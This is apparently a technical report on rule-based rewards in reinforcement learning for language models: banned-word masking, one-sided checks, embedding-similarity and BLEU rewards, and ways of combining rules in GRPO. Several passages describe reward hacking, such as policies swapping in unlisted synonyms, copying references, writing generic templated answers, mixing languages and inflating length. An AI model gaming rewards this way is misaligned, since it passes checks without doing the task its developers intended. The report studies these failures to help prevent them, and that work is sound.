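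Masking a token prevents it from appearing on any prompt and requires no training. A penalty does not guarantee that the token will never appear. If a trained policy still uses a banned word in 1% of its outputs, a service that produces 10,000 outputs a day will include the word in about 100 of them.

However, the guarantee covers tokens, not strings. If the developer masks only the single token for "delve", the model can still build the word from smaller tokens. The developer can block commas by masking every token that contains one. An em dash takes more care because its usual encoding has three bytes, and some tokenisers let the model output them one at a time.

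Paech and colleagues compared masking with other ways to remove overused words and phrases from fiction. Gemma-3-12b, for example, used the name "Elara" about 85,500 times as often as human writers do. The researchers compiled lists of 2,000 to 8,000 such words and phrases, and a judge model graded the resulting stories. The unmodified model scored 67.8 out of 100. With the longest list, using a strong negative bias to effectively mask the first token of each banned item reduced the score to 28. The text became repetitive and incoherent because banning so many first tokens also blocked ordinary words that start with them.

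Their sampler instead lets a whole banned phrase appear, then returns to where it began, lowers the probability of the phrase's first token and draws again. This removed every listed phrase and slightly improved the writing. It also reduced generation speed by 69% with 1,000 items and 96% with 8,000, though few applications would need lists that long. The ban's strength is adjustable, so "tapestry" can be rare in general but still appear in an essay about tapestries. A fixed penalty would penalize the word in that essay too, unless the developer wrote an exception.

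To avoid the loss of speed, the researchers also trained the model to avoid the banned phrases itself. They cut a story off just before a banned phrase and adjusted the scores for the next token only, for example lowering "Elara" and raising names such as "Nadia" and "Freya". This targets the offending token as precisely as a penalty on that token would, though it isn't reinforcement learning. It removed 83% to 92% of occurrences and left the writing score between 67.3 and 68.9. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains on preferred and rejected outputs, removed about 81% when applied to the same examples and lowered the score to between 54.6 and 63.0.

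The new method stops adjusting a token once its alternatives lead by a set margin. Without that limit, suppression rose from 85% to 98%, but the writing score fell sharply to 19.6. A reward penalty has no built-in limit and keeps training the model against the word as long as some rollouts in a group contain it and others don't. A developer who must eliminate a word completely may do better to train moderately and use a filter or a sampler to handle the last few per cent.

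### The same meaning in other words

The ban on "obviously" is meant to stop a model from talking down to people. Suppose that, without the ban, 60 out of 100 explanations would contain "obviously", 20 "of course", 10 "clearly" and 10 no such phrase. Masking removes the first option and keeps the others in proportion, so 50 would now contain "of course", 25 "clearly" and 25 neither. The share of condescending explanations falls only from 90% to 75%.

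A penalty in training tends to have a similar effect. GRPO reinforces the sampled rollouts that avoid the banned term, and most of those will contain the nearest substitute, because it was already the next most likely continuation. For example, "very tired" becomes "extremely tired", and a banned "in conclusion" becomes "to sum up". Paech and colleagues cite earlier work on machine translation in which models got around bans by slightly changing the spelling or using related forms of the word.

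Adding the substitutes to the list helps for a while, but each addition also penalises some legitimate text. A ban on "of course" rejects "the price of course materials", and a ban on "clearly" rejects "please write clearly". Eventually the policy may find phrasings that no one would think to list, such as "as any child could tell you". Similarly, penalising strings in a model's written reasoning can leave the underlying behaviour unchanged.

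### Checks that can only prove failure

A banned string can still be useful evidence of a property it doesn't define, but the check is one-sided. If a letter must be formal, finding "gonna" shows that it has failed, while not finding it shows very little. The same is true of running one test on a program or checking one condition of a puzzle solution.

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured how one-sided several checks are. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, their program checked only the format and whether each entry was of a permitted kind. Every solution it rejected was wrong, but so were 73% of the solutions it accepted from a 4-billion-parameter model. For programming problems checked with public test cases, the share of accepted solutions that were wrong ranged from 21% to 65%.

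GRPO treats acceptance as success. If six rollouts in a group of eight pass such a check, each gets an advantage of +0.58, although four or five of them may be wrong. The researchers' method, NOPO, never reinforces an accepted rollout. It only makes rejected ones less likely, with a loss for each rejected output $y$ of

$$L(y) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

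where $\beta$ is a constant and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The pressure weakens as it takes effect. With $\beta = 1$, it has fallen to a fifth of its initial strength by the time the output is one ninth as likely as it was under the reference model.

Lowering the probability of failed rollouts doesn't control which outputs become more likely, and if every rollout in a group fails, the probability may move to other failures. NOPO therefore multiplies the group's loss by the share of its rollouts that were accepted. If six of eight are accepted, the two rejected rollouts count at 75% strength, and if none are accepted, the group has no effect.

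The researchers trained two models on programming, logic and mathematics using only such incomplete checks, and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was truly correct:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Best other method, on average | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.9% | 48.9% | 50.7% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.9% | 48.3% | 48.8% | 52.1% |

These averages cover five benchmarks, and NOPO led on all but one, where GRPO was slightly ahead with the larger model. Measuring success within 16 attempts rewards variety, which favors NOPO because it doesn't concentrate on particular solutions. Its advantage could therefore be smaller for a user who asks only once.

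The researchers didn't test banned words, and the method suits some bans better than others because it relies on rejections being correct. Rejecting a formal letter for containing "gonna" is correct unless the letter is quoting someone. Rejecting an explanation as condescending because it contains "obviously" is less reliable, since the word also appears in harmless sentences such as "the two answers are not obviously different." Even where rejections are reliable, suppressing rejected outputs gives the policy no reason to prefer a formal letter to an informal one that avoids the listed words.

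## Embedding-similarity rewards: scoring closeness in meaning

A banned-string rule makes some wordings less likely but doesn't specify what the model should write instead. For a headline, a translation or an explanation, a developer can often supply one good example, called the reference, and reward outputs that mean roughly the same. If the reference is "The parcel arrives on Monday", the reward should accept "Your package will be here Monday" and reject "The parcel arrives on Friday". An exact-match rule wrongly rejects the paraphrase, while an embedding-similarity reward should accept it but may also accept the sentence with the wrong day.

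### From a sentence to a vector

An encoder splits a text into tokens and computes a vector for each one, taking the surrounding tokens into account. It then has to reduce these to a single vector for the whole text. A common method, which *HAMMER* (2025) uses, is mean pooling. If $h_t$ is the vector of token $t$ in a text $x$ of $|x|$ tokens, the sentence embedding is

$$E(x) = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t=1}^{|x|} h_t$$

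An average of token vectors doesn't automatically reflect meaning, so the encoder needs training. The standard approach goes back to Sentence-BERT, which Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych introduced in 2019. They passed two sentences separately through the same network, pooled each sentence's token vectors into one, and trained the network so that a classifier could tell from the two resulting vectors whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. Because each sentence has its own vector, a program can store a reference's vector and compare thousands of outputs with it using little computation.

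Many later encoders learn from pairs of texts with the same meaning, such as a sentence and its translation. For each pair of vectors $(u_i, v_i)$ in a batch, training minimises

$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(u_i, v_i)/T}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(u_i, v_j)/T}}$$

where $T$ is a constant. In a batch of 32 pairs, the loss is low when each sentence is closer to its own partner than to the other 31 texts. Those are usually about something else, so an encoder can do well by representing the topic alone. Training of this kind puts little pressure on it to separate Monday from Friday.

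Cosine similarity then measures the angle between two vectors. Suppose an encoder had only two dimensions and assigned (4, 3) to the parcel sentence and (3, 4) to the package sentence. Both vectors have length 5, so their cosine is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. A sentence about penguins at (−3, 4) would score (−12 + 12)/25 = 0 against the parcel sentence. A text at (8, 6) would score 1 against the parcel sentence, because only a vector's direction counts. Real encoders use hundreds of dimensions, but the calculation is the same.

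### Three forms of the reward

Let $s$ be the cosine between the output and the reference. The hard threshold defined at the start of the report pays 1 if $s$ reaches $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. A softer form pays nothing up to the threshold and rescales the rest:

$$R_{\text{scaled}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

With a threshold of 0.7, a similarity of 0.85 earns 0.15/0.30 = 0.5. The choice of form changes what GRPO reinforces, as a group of four rollouts shows:

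| Similarity | Advantage, hard threshold at 0.7 | Advantage, threshold and rescale | Advantage, plain cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −1.00 | −0.63 | −1.26 |
| 0.69 | −1.00 | −0.63 | −0.25 |
| 0.71 | +1.00 | −0.47 | −0.03 |
| 0.85 | +1.00 | +1.73 | +1.54 |

Under the hard threshold, similarities of 0.71 and 0.85 earn the same reward, while 0.69 fails. Once the policy passes reliably, training stops improving it, but also stops pushing it to raise the score by any available means. A graded reward keeps pushing the policy towards a similarity of 1, which a verbatim copy of the reference is certain to reach.

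Graded scores are rarely exactly equal, and GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so similarities between 0.880 and 0.884 can produce advantages as large as similarities between 0.4 and 0.8. The policy may then learn from differences that are only noise in the encoder. *RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025), a method for training models to write social-media posts, sets the advantage to zero when the standard deviation falls below one millionth. This rule excludes groups with practically identical scores, but not groups whose scores differ by 0.004.

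The third form subtracts a baseline. Explanations of exam questions all resemble one another in vocabulary and structure, so an encoder gives even unrelated ones a high similarity. Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, averaged the embeddings of randomly chosen texts from their dataset into a vector $\bar v$ and used the reward

$$R_{\text{base}} = 4\left[\cos\big(E(o), E(y)\big) - \cos\big(E(o), \bar v\big)\right]$$

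This baseline affects training in GRPO because it differs between outputs, whereas a constant subtracted from every reward would cancel when the group's mean is subtracted. Suppose a generic explanation has a similarity of 0.85 to the reference and 0.75 to the average text, while a specific one has 0.83 and 0.60. Plain cosine similarity gives the generic explanation a higher reward. With the baseline, the generic one scores 4 × (0.85 − 0.75) = 0.40 and the specific one 4 × (0.83 − 0.60) = 0.92. The factor of 4 spreads the scores over roughly 0 to 1, so that they are large enough to matter alongside other rewards.

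### Choosing a threshold

A threshold that works for one encoder may be useless for another. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared encoders on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. For pairs rated between 0 and 0.2 out of 1, most encoders gave cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, but the widely used E5 encoders gave cosines between 0.6 and 1. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore reject many unrelated pairs with one encoder but accept many with another. The cosine is useful mainly for ranking, since all the encoders generally gave higher scores to pairs that people rated more similar.

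A developer can calibrate the threshold by scoring acceptable and unacceptable outputs on the same topic against their references. Using random texts in place of the unacceptable outputs would make the task look easier than it is. If the two sets of scores overlap heavily, no threshold will separate them well, and the developer needs a different encoder or an additional rule.

The threshold also has to suit the policy, because most groups produce no update if rollouts hardly ever reach it. The Tibetan study described below set the threshold at a level of adequacy the policy had already reached before reinforcement learning, so that the reward would distinguish acceptable outputs from better ones.

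### When partial credit helps

A graded reward is attractive mainly because it can guide a policy that never produces an exact match. Plashchinsky (2025) tested this in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on five tasks, including giving antonyms, sorting words into categories and copying a text. A stronger model, gpt-4o-mini, supplied the references. The reward was the cosine, set to zero if negative and raised to a power $\alpha$ that can sharpen the differences. With $\alpha = 4$, a cosine of 0.9 earns 0.66 and a cosine of 0.7 earns 0.24.

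A reward given only for correct outputs stayed near zero on all five tasks throughout 100,000 training episodes. The similarity reward rose on all of them, for example from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5 on categories. These figures measure reward, not accuracy. On the copying task, the reward levelled off between 0.6 and 0.8, although an exact copy scores 1. On antonyms, it approached 0.7 to 0.8, but words such as "hot" and "cold" often have similar embeddings, so a wrong word can earn partial credit. The experiments show that graded similarity gives a weak policy something to learn from, but not that the policy learned the tasks.

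Partial credit matters less when the policy already finds exact matches. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) compared two rewards in the last phase of training a 760-million-parameter model to predict how texts continue. The model averaged 18.0 on 12 long-text tasks when rewarded for exact matches and 17.5 when rewarded for cosine similarity between its internal vectors.

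### Teaching a model Tibetan

In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the threshold-and-rescale form to improve Qwen3-4B's Tibetan. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce reference texts token by token. When the texts are few and narrow in subject, SFT often damages the model's existing abilities. Zhang and colleagues expected less damage from a reward that lets the model choose its own wording.

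They turned CINO, a multilingual network with added support for Tibetan, into a sentence encoder. They trained the encoder on Chinese–Tibetan sentence pairs with the contrastive method described above, then froze it. Next, they gave the policy a short round of SFT on 5,000 examples so that it could write in the correct script. Finally, they trained the policy with GRPO, using eight rollouts per prompt, on about 90,000 sentence pairs for Tibetan–Chinese translation and about 15,000 articles for writing Tibetan headlines.

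Because the encoder places Chinese and Tibetan sentences with the same meaning close together, an output that mixes the two languages can still score well. The researchers therefore added a second reward, based on the Unicode ranges of the characters, that pays 1 for an output in a consistent language and 0 for a mixed one. (The next section covers how they weighted the two.)

After the short round of SFT, GRPO raised the average similarity from 0.56 to 0.72 on translation and from 0.58 to 0.64 on headlines. Training rewarded similarity directly, so word overlap with the references is the more independent measure. It also rose, with BLEU going from 0.395 to 0.452 on translation and ROUGE-L from 0.220 to 0.253 on headlines.

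The harder comparison is with a model that had SFT on all the data:

| Measure | Translation, SFT | Translation, GRPO | Headlines, SFT | Headlines, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (BLEU or ROUGE-L) | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.310 | 0.253 |
| Similarity to reference | 0.828 | 0.716 | 0.650 | 0.640 |
| Chinese reading comprehension | 41.82 | 46.97 | 44.20 | 45.10 |
| Preferred by GPT-5.2 as judge | 59.2% | 33.5% | 35.1% | 51.2% |

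On translation, SFT scored higher on every measure of the task, including the similarity that GRPO was trained to maximize. The GRPO model kept more of its Chinese ability, scoring 5.15 points higher on CMRC, a reading-comprehension benchmark. On headlines, the judge preferred the GRPO model's outputs by 16.1 percentage points (the paper's introduction calls this a 16.1% higher win rate), although they shared fewer words with the references. An article can have many good headlines, so closely imitating one reference is less useful for headlines than for translation.

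The paper's claim that the method "virtually eliminates" the damage to other abilities is too strong. On Chinese passages, the average negative log-likelihood per token, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, went from 2.61 in the original model to 2.85 with GRPO and 3.25 with SFT. It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the reward, because SFT ran for three epochs and GRPO for only one, and SFT's learning rate was forty times higher. This concern is partly addressed by the average KL divergence from the original model, which was about the same for both (0.041 and 0.040), so GRPO had not simply left the model unchanged.

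They also varied the reward on the translation task. Similarity with the language check scored 0.716, BLEU with the language check 0.638, and all three together 0.618. These scores measure similarity, which favours a reward based on similarity. Without the language check, BLEU and similarity together scored only 0.231, and the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese. This confirms that the check was necessary, but exploitation of the encoder is hard to square with the low score, because outputs that exploit an encoder should score highly on it, so training may simply have broken down.

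### Explaining exam answers

Pappone and colleagues applied the baseline form to explanations of questions from Italian medical-school entrance exams, using tutors' explanations as references. Their policy was an 8-billion-parameter model already further pretrained on textbooks and trained with SFT on exam questions. They computed similarity with a 600-million-parameter encoder. They also gave separate rewards for an exactly correct answer, the required tags and a non-empty reasoning block.

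In other runs, the researchers replaced the similarity reward with ROUGE-L or with a language-model judge. They then had three judge models compare explanations in pairs and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses:

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 1467 |
| Textbooks and SFT, no GRPO | 1485 |
| GRPO with a judge's score | 1481 |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 1507 |
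| GRPO with similarity and ROUGE-L | 1542 |
| GRPO with similarity | 1554 |

Similarity's 47-point lead over ROUGE-L corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons. Its 12-point lead over the combined reward corresponds to only 52%, so the claim that ROUGE-L harms the signal has little support. Accuracy on a set of logic, mathematics and physics questions was nearly identical with the three main rewards, at 58.1% for similarity and 58.0% for the others. The similarity reward made explanations more convincing to the judge models but did not make answers more accurate. No human readers took part.

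### Rewarding shared words

BLEU and ROUGE are older and cheaper ways to compare an output with a reference. BLEU calculates $p_n$, the share of the output's sequences of $n$ words that also occur in the reference, for $n$ from 1 to 4, and combines them:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

The brevity penalty $BP$ is below 1 when the output is shorter than the reference. ROUGE puts more weight on how much of the reference the output covers. Its variant ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order.

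"The parcel arrives on Friday" shares with the Monday reference 4 of its 5 words, 3 of its 4 word pairs, 2 of its 3 triples and 1 of its 2 four-word sequences. Its BLEU score is (0.8 × 0.75 × 0.67 × 0.5)^(1/4) = 0.67. The correct paraphrase, "Your package will be here Monday", shares only the word "Monday" and scores 0 unless the program smooths the zero counts. On short texts, BLEU can therefore rank a false statement above a true one.

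BLEU does surprisingly well on longer texts. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested it on about 900 pairs of chatbot answers from which users had picked the better one. With references from five strong models, BLEU matched the users' choice in 74.2% of cases, compared with 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.1% for always picking the longer answer. A long answer contains many names, numbers and formatting marks that any good answer would share, and these can outweigh differences in phrasing.

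The researchers then trained with GRPO on 5,000 prompts where the model's initial BLEU score was low. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average over four instruction-following benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6 with BLEU and to 45.9 with the reward model. With a random reward it reached only 35.3, so the improvement came from BLEU itself. Reinforcement learning wasn't necessary for this gain, since SFT for the same number of steps reached 45.8. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, the researchers replaced BLEU with BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual tokens instead of one vector per text. With five references per prompt, training with either reward gave an average of 44.2.

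The choice of references affected results more than the choice between comparing words and comparing embeddings. On the same 1,000 prompts, training with a BLEU reward led to an average score of 45.3 with references from the original dataset but 34.6 with references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, barely above the untrained model. Length may explain the gap, because Gemini's references averaged about 670 tokens while training limited outputs to 512, so even complete answers incurred the brevity penalty. Chang and colleagues also found that BLEU scores matched users' judgments poorly on mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look very different.

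Word overlap is therefore a reasonable choice for long, factual or heavily formatted answers when the reference answers are strong and of suitable length. Embedding similarity is more suitable when good outputs can differ widely in wording, as with headlines and explanations.

### A scorer trained on quality ratings

A network can read the reference and the output together and predict a score, instead of measuring the distance between two separate vectors. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained such a scorer, PrefBERT, in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. It has 150 million parameters and was trained on about 19,000 pairs of a reference and an answer, each rated for quality from 1 to 5. Because PrefBERT processes both texts at once, it can compare "Monday" with "Friday" directly, which plain embedding similarity can't do. It is a small reward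 model rather than a rule-based reward, since it learned from judgments of quality.

The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 chat models with GRPO to answer open-ended questions, using a different reward in each run. They measured the share of answers that received a rating of at least 4 out of 5, from GPT-4 on the whole test set and from human annotators on 150 prompts:

| Training reward | 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-4 | 3 billion parameters, GPT-4 | 3 billion parameters, people |
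|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.9% | 53.2% | 37.8% |
| ROUGE-L | 8.8% | 40.7% | 41.7% |
| BERTScore | 6.5% | 47.9% | 41.5% |
| PrefBERT | 65.4% | 70.7% | 51.0% |
| 3-billion-parameter reward model | 65.7% | 71.6% | 31.7% |

GPT-4 rated both models worse after training with ROUGE-L or BERTScore as the reward than without that training. The human annotators found slight improvements, but differences of about four points on 150 prompts are small, and the annotators were four of the paper's authors, though the tool hid the models' names from them.

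These results seem to contradict *BLEUBERI*, where the same kinds of reward worked about as well as a reward model. The references and starting models probably explain much of the difference. Chang and colleagues mostly trained base models that could barely follow instructions, so almost any competent reference was an improvement. Li and colleagues trained chat models, and many of their references were casual answers from Reddit. Their SFT models, which imitate the references directly, received good ratings from GPT-4 only about 14% of the time. A policy that already writes better than its references gets worse as it becomes more like them.

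### Negations, doses and swapped roles

These training results don't show which errors a similarity reward can detect. Researchers can test this without training a model by making a small edit that changes a sentence's meaning, then measuring the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two versions.

Cao's opening example has "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" as the reference. A paraphrase from a standard dataset, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", has a human similarity rating of 0.96. The other sentence is a simple negation of the reference:

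| Encoder | Similarity to paraphrase | Similarity to negation |
|---|---|---|
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Eight of the nine encoders in this example scored the negation higher than the paraphrase, and one scored them equally. Suppose a group contains four rollouts with the paraphrase and four with the negation, and gte-base supplies the reward. No threshold rewards only the paraphrases, because the negations score higher. With a threshold of 0.9, only the negations pass, and each gets an advantage of +1. With a threshold of 0.8, all eight rollouts pass and there is no update.

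Over the whole dataset, encoders did better on close paraphrases. The paraphrase outscored the negation in 77% of pairs with a human rating above 0.8, but the negation scored higher in slightly more than half of pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8. Cao concludes that these encoders rate a negated sentence as roughly equivalent to the original because topic and sentence structure dominate the score. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) reports a similar case with the encoder GTE-large, in which the negation of a reference answer was closer to the reference than every other sentence compared except the conclusion of the model's actual answer.

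The information may be present in the vector but too small to affect the cosine. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined text encoders that researchers trained together with image encoders, and found that adding "not" to a phrase moved its vector in a fairly consistent direction, by about 31% of the vector's length. That sounds substantial. However, the cosine of two vectors of length 1 at a distance $d$ from each other is

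$$\cos = 1 - \frac{d^2}{2}$$

With $d = 0.31$, this gives a similarity of 0.95. A consistent, measurable shift therefore lowers it by only 0.05, which is less than the difference between many paraphrases.

Cao's measurements don't cover changes to numbers or to who did what to whom, but the way encoders work suggests similar trouble there. "Take 5 mg twice a day" and "Take 50 mg twice a day" differ only in the dose, and mean pooling averages the dose's token vectors with all the others. In a text of 12 tokens, a change to one token vector moves the average by only a twelfth as much. The other token vectors also shift, because each depends on its context, but training on pairs from different topics does little to enlarge that shift.

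"The nurse called the doctor" and "The doctor called the nurse" contain the same words in a different order. If token vectors did not depend on context, both sentences would have the same average vector and a cosine similarity of exactly 1, so any difference between their embeddings comes from how the encoder handles context. A developer who needs to reject wrong doses or swapped roles should measure the similarity of such pairs with the chosen encoder before training.

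A single false claim in a fluent text is even harder for an embedding-similarity reward to detect. If nine of ten equally long sentences in an explanation are correct, about nine tenths of the averaged embedding comes from correct text. A short, accurate answer that omits some of the reference's detail may well score lower than that explanation. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) provides indirect evidence: a trained scorer called POLAR predicted preferences between answers clearly better than similarity to a reference did, even when that similarity was computed with OpenAI's strongest embedding model.

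Similarity rewards can also give high scores to incorrect programs. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) describes a reward based partly on the similarity between a generated program and a reference program, measured with a Sentence-BERT model. Changing a minus sign to a plus sign would leave nearly all of the program's text intact but change the cost of the pens from 32 dollars to 40. Running the program would expose the error.

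### What goes wrong in training

Tests on fixed pairs show that an encoder makes scoring errors, but a policy learns a mistake only if it samples that mistake and the encoder scores it above better rollouts in the group. A model that translates competently rarely negates a sentence by accident. Zhang, Pappone, Li and their colleagues don't report how often their trained policies dropped a negation or changed a figure.

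Researchers saw cruder problems in training. Zhang and colleagues' policy mixed languages when there was no penalty for doing so. On Plashchinsky's task of turning positive sentences into negative ones, the reward jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there. Meanwhile, the policy's outputs lost nearly all their variety, which suggests it had settled on one pattern of rewriting. He warns that generic or templated responses can score well without meeting the task's requirements.

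Li and colleagues observed that models trained with ROUGE-L and BERTScore wrote generically. When a prompt asked for a list of AI technologies to be sorted into categories, these models tended to define each technology instead. A definition of machine learning shares vocabulary and topic with almost any good answer about it. The researchers suspect that the rewards varied too little to guide training. Over the whole run, the average reward rose by only 0.05 for ROUGE-L and 0.25 for BERTScore. GRPO rescales small differences, so a narrow range doesn't by itself weaken the update, but more of the update may come from noise.

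Krishnan and Evans's social-media system scores a new post by comparing it with every past post, multiplying each similarity by a weight between 0 and 1 for the past post's success, and taking the maximum. A word-for-word copy of the most successful post has a similarity of 1 and a weight of 1, so it would get the highest possible score, whatever the new post was meant to be about. The system therefore checks for echoing, repetition and lack of variety before computing the similarity, and penalizes outputs that fail. The researchers report improvements in quality but leave a comprehensive evaluation to future work.

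### Better encoders, trained scorers and extra rules

If ordinary training rarely shows an encoder two texts on the same topic with opposite meanings, developers can add such texts, known as hard negatives. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tunes encoders on groups of three sentences generated by a language model, chosen to contrast negated and hedged statements with plain ones. The variety of these examples mattered more than their number.

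Cao leaves the encoder unchanged and reweights the dimensions of its vectors. The cosine is a sum of one term per dimension, so Cao can calculate how much each dimension helps to rank a paraphrase above a negation. Cao averages this over many examples and gives the helpful dimensions more weight. In a simplified example, the reference is (0.98, 0.20), the paraphrase is (0.80, 0.60) and the negation is (0.98, −0.20). The negation has a cosine of 0.92 with the reference, and the paraphrase has 0.90, so the negation ranks higher. Doubling the second coordinate of every vector changes the cosines to 0.71 for the negation and 0.83 for the paraphrase, which reverses the ranking.

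Cao reports significantly better recognition of negation but recommends the weights only for tasks that depend on it, because other tasks need the emphasis on topic. These results also come from fixed test pairs. Training pushes a policy toward outputs that the improved encoder still scores too highly, so a better result on fixed pairs is encouraging but doesn't guarantee a better trained model.

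Trained scorers are better supported by training results, since PrefBERT improved the models that plain similarity had failed to improve. They also bring back the risks of learned rewards. Li and colleagues' larger reward model scored long answers so highly that, by step 60, the 3-billion-parameter policy trained with it was reaching the 1,024-token limit. Its answers averaged 710 words, compared with 258 for the policy trained with PrefBERT. GPT-4 rated the long answers highly, but the human annotators did not. PrefBERT may have a milder bias towards Markdown formatting, since the share of answers using it rose from 29% to 81% during training.

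Extra rules suit errors that a program can isolate. For the dose, a few lines of code can compare the figures in the two texts:

```python
import re

def same_figures(output, reference):
    find = lambda text: sorted(re.findall(r"\d+(?:\.\d+)?", text))
    return find(output) == find(reference)
```

This check rejects "50 mg" when the reference answer is "5 mg", regardless of the encoder's score. It also wrongly rejects "five milligrams" and "5.0 mg", and wrongly accepts "5 g" because it ignores units. The normalisation methods used for exact matching can fix these cases. A rule for negation is less reliable, because searching for "not" would miss "fails to" and would reject "not until Monday" as a paraphrase of "on Monday at the earliest". A word search also can't distinguish the nurse and doctor sentences, because both contain the same words.

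## Combining several rules into one reward

Adding the dose check to an embedding-similarity reward gives every rollout two scores, but GRPO needs a single number. How the program combines the scores determines whether a high score on one rule can offset a violation of another.

### Four ways to combine rules

The most common method is a weighted sum of the separate rewards $r_k$:

$$R_{\text{sum}}(o) = \sum_k w_k\,r_k(o)$$

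The weights determine how much gain on one rule offsets a loss on another. If similarity has a weight of 1 and the dose check has a weight of 0.1, getting the dose wrong increases the total reward whenever it raises similarity by more than 0.1.

A gate multiplies instead of adding. If $g(o)$ is 1 for outputs that pass the essential rule and 0 for the rest, then

$$R_{\text{gate}}(o) = g(o)\,R_{\text{other}}(o)$$

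A high similarity score can no longer make up for a wrong dose. But if every rollout in a group fails the gate, the group produces no update. The other rewards must also never be negative, or the policy could learn to fail the gate to avoid a penalty.

Staging changes the weights on a schedule. For example, *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) gradually raises the influence of a reward based on a knowledge graph, a structured network of facts. Staging can keep a difficult rule from dominating the reward signal early on, but until a rule's weight rises, it has little effect on the policy, which may learn behaviors that later training has to reverse.

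The fourth method sets a limit on violations and lets the training program find the weight. If $\hat v$ is the share of rollouts in the current batch that break the rule, $d$ the share the developer will tolerate and $\eta$ a step size, the program subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward for each violation and updates it after every batch:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat v - d)\big)$$

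If the limit is 1%, the step size is 2 and 10% of rollouts break the rule, the penalty rises by 0.18. It falls once the violation rate drops below 1%. Safe RLHF (2023) uses this approach to balance helpfulness against harmlessness. The limit applies to the average violation rate, so the policy can still break the rule on the few prompts where doing so increases the reward most.

### The Tibetan reward as a sum and as a gate

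Zhang and colleagues call language consistency a "hard constraint" in their Tibetan study, but their formula adds it to the similarity reward:

$$R = 1.5\,R_{\text{sim}} + 1.0\,R_{\text{lang}}$$

Here $R_{\text{sim}}$ is the rescaled similarity score and $R_{\text{lang}}$ is the pass-or-fail language check. Three possible outputs show the difference between this sum, a gate and a sum with a heavier weight on consistency:

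| Output | Similarity score | Sum, weights 1.5 and 1.0 | Gate | Sum, weights 1.5 and 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed languages | 1.0 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Consistent | 0.3 | 1.45 | 0.30 | 2.45 |
| Consistent | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

Under the published weights, the mixed-language output scores higher than both consistent ones. In a group of four mixed-language rollouts and four consistent rollouts that score 0.05 lower, GRPO normalises the rewards to advantages of +1 and −1, so the update favours mixing languages. The gate reverses the signs. This follows from the formula, and the study did not observe this failure.

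A mixed output would also earn a higher reward than a consistent one only in an unusual group, because its similarity score would have to be more than 1.0/1.5, or about 0.67, higher. With an illustrative threshold of 0.55, the mixed output would need a cosine above 0.85 to beat even a consistent output at the threshold. The average cosine on translation after training was only 0.72.

The gate also has a weakness. It gives the third output the same score as the first, so a policy that writes pure but inaccurate Tibetan gets no credit for avoiding Chinese. Giving consistency a weight above 1.5 solves both problems, because every consistent output then scores higher than every mixed one. However, in groups that contain both kinds, the language term then dominates the standard deviation, which shrinks the effect of differences in translation quality.

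### What normalising a sum hides

Suppose a group has two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rules. If one rollout passes neither rule and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1 and the advantages are −1 and +1. If the second rollout passes both rules, the totals are 0 and 2, but the standard deviation used to normalize them also doubles, so the advantages are still −1 and +1.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, argue that passing both rules should produce a stronger update. Their method normalises each reward within the group before adding:

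$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \bar r_k}{s_k}$$

where $\bar r_k$ and $s_k$ are the group's mean and standard deviation for reward $k$. The second case now gives −2 and +2. A further step rescales the advantages across the whole batch, so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

A sum also hides which rule a rollout passed. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that GRPO gives equal advantages to any two outputs in a group with the same weighted total. In the following group of eight, a correct answer that is too long has the same total as a short wrong one:

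| Rollouts | Correct | Within length limit | Advantage, sum first | Advantage, normalise first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | +0.58 | +1.35 |
| 5 | no | yes | +0.58 | +0.40 |
| 2 | no | no | −1.73 | −1.67 |

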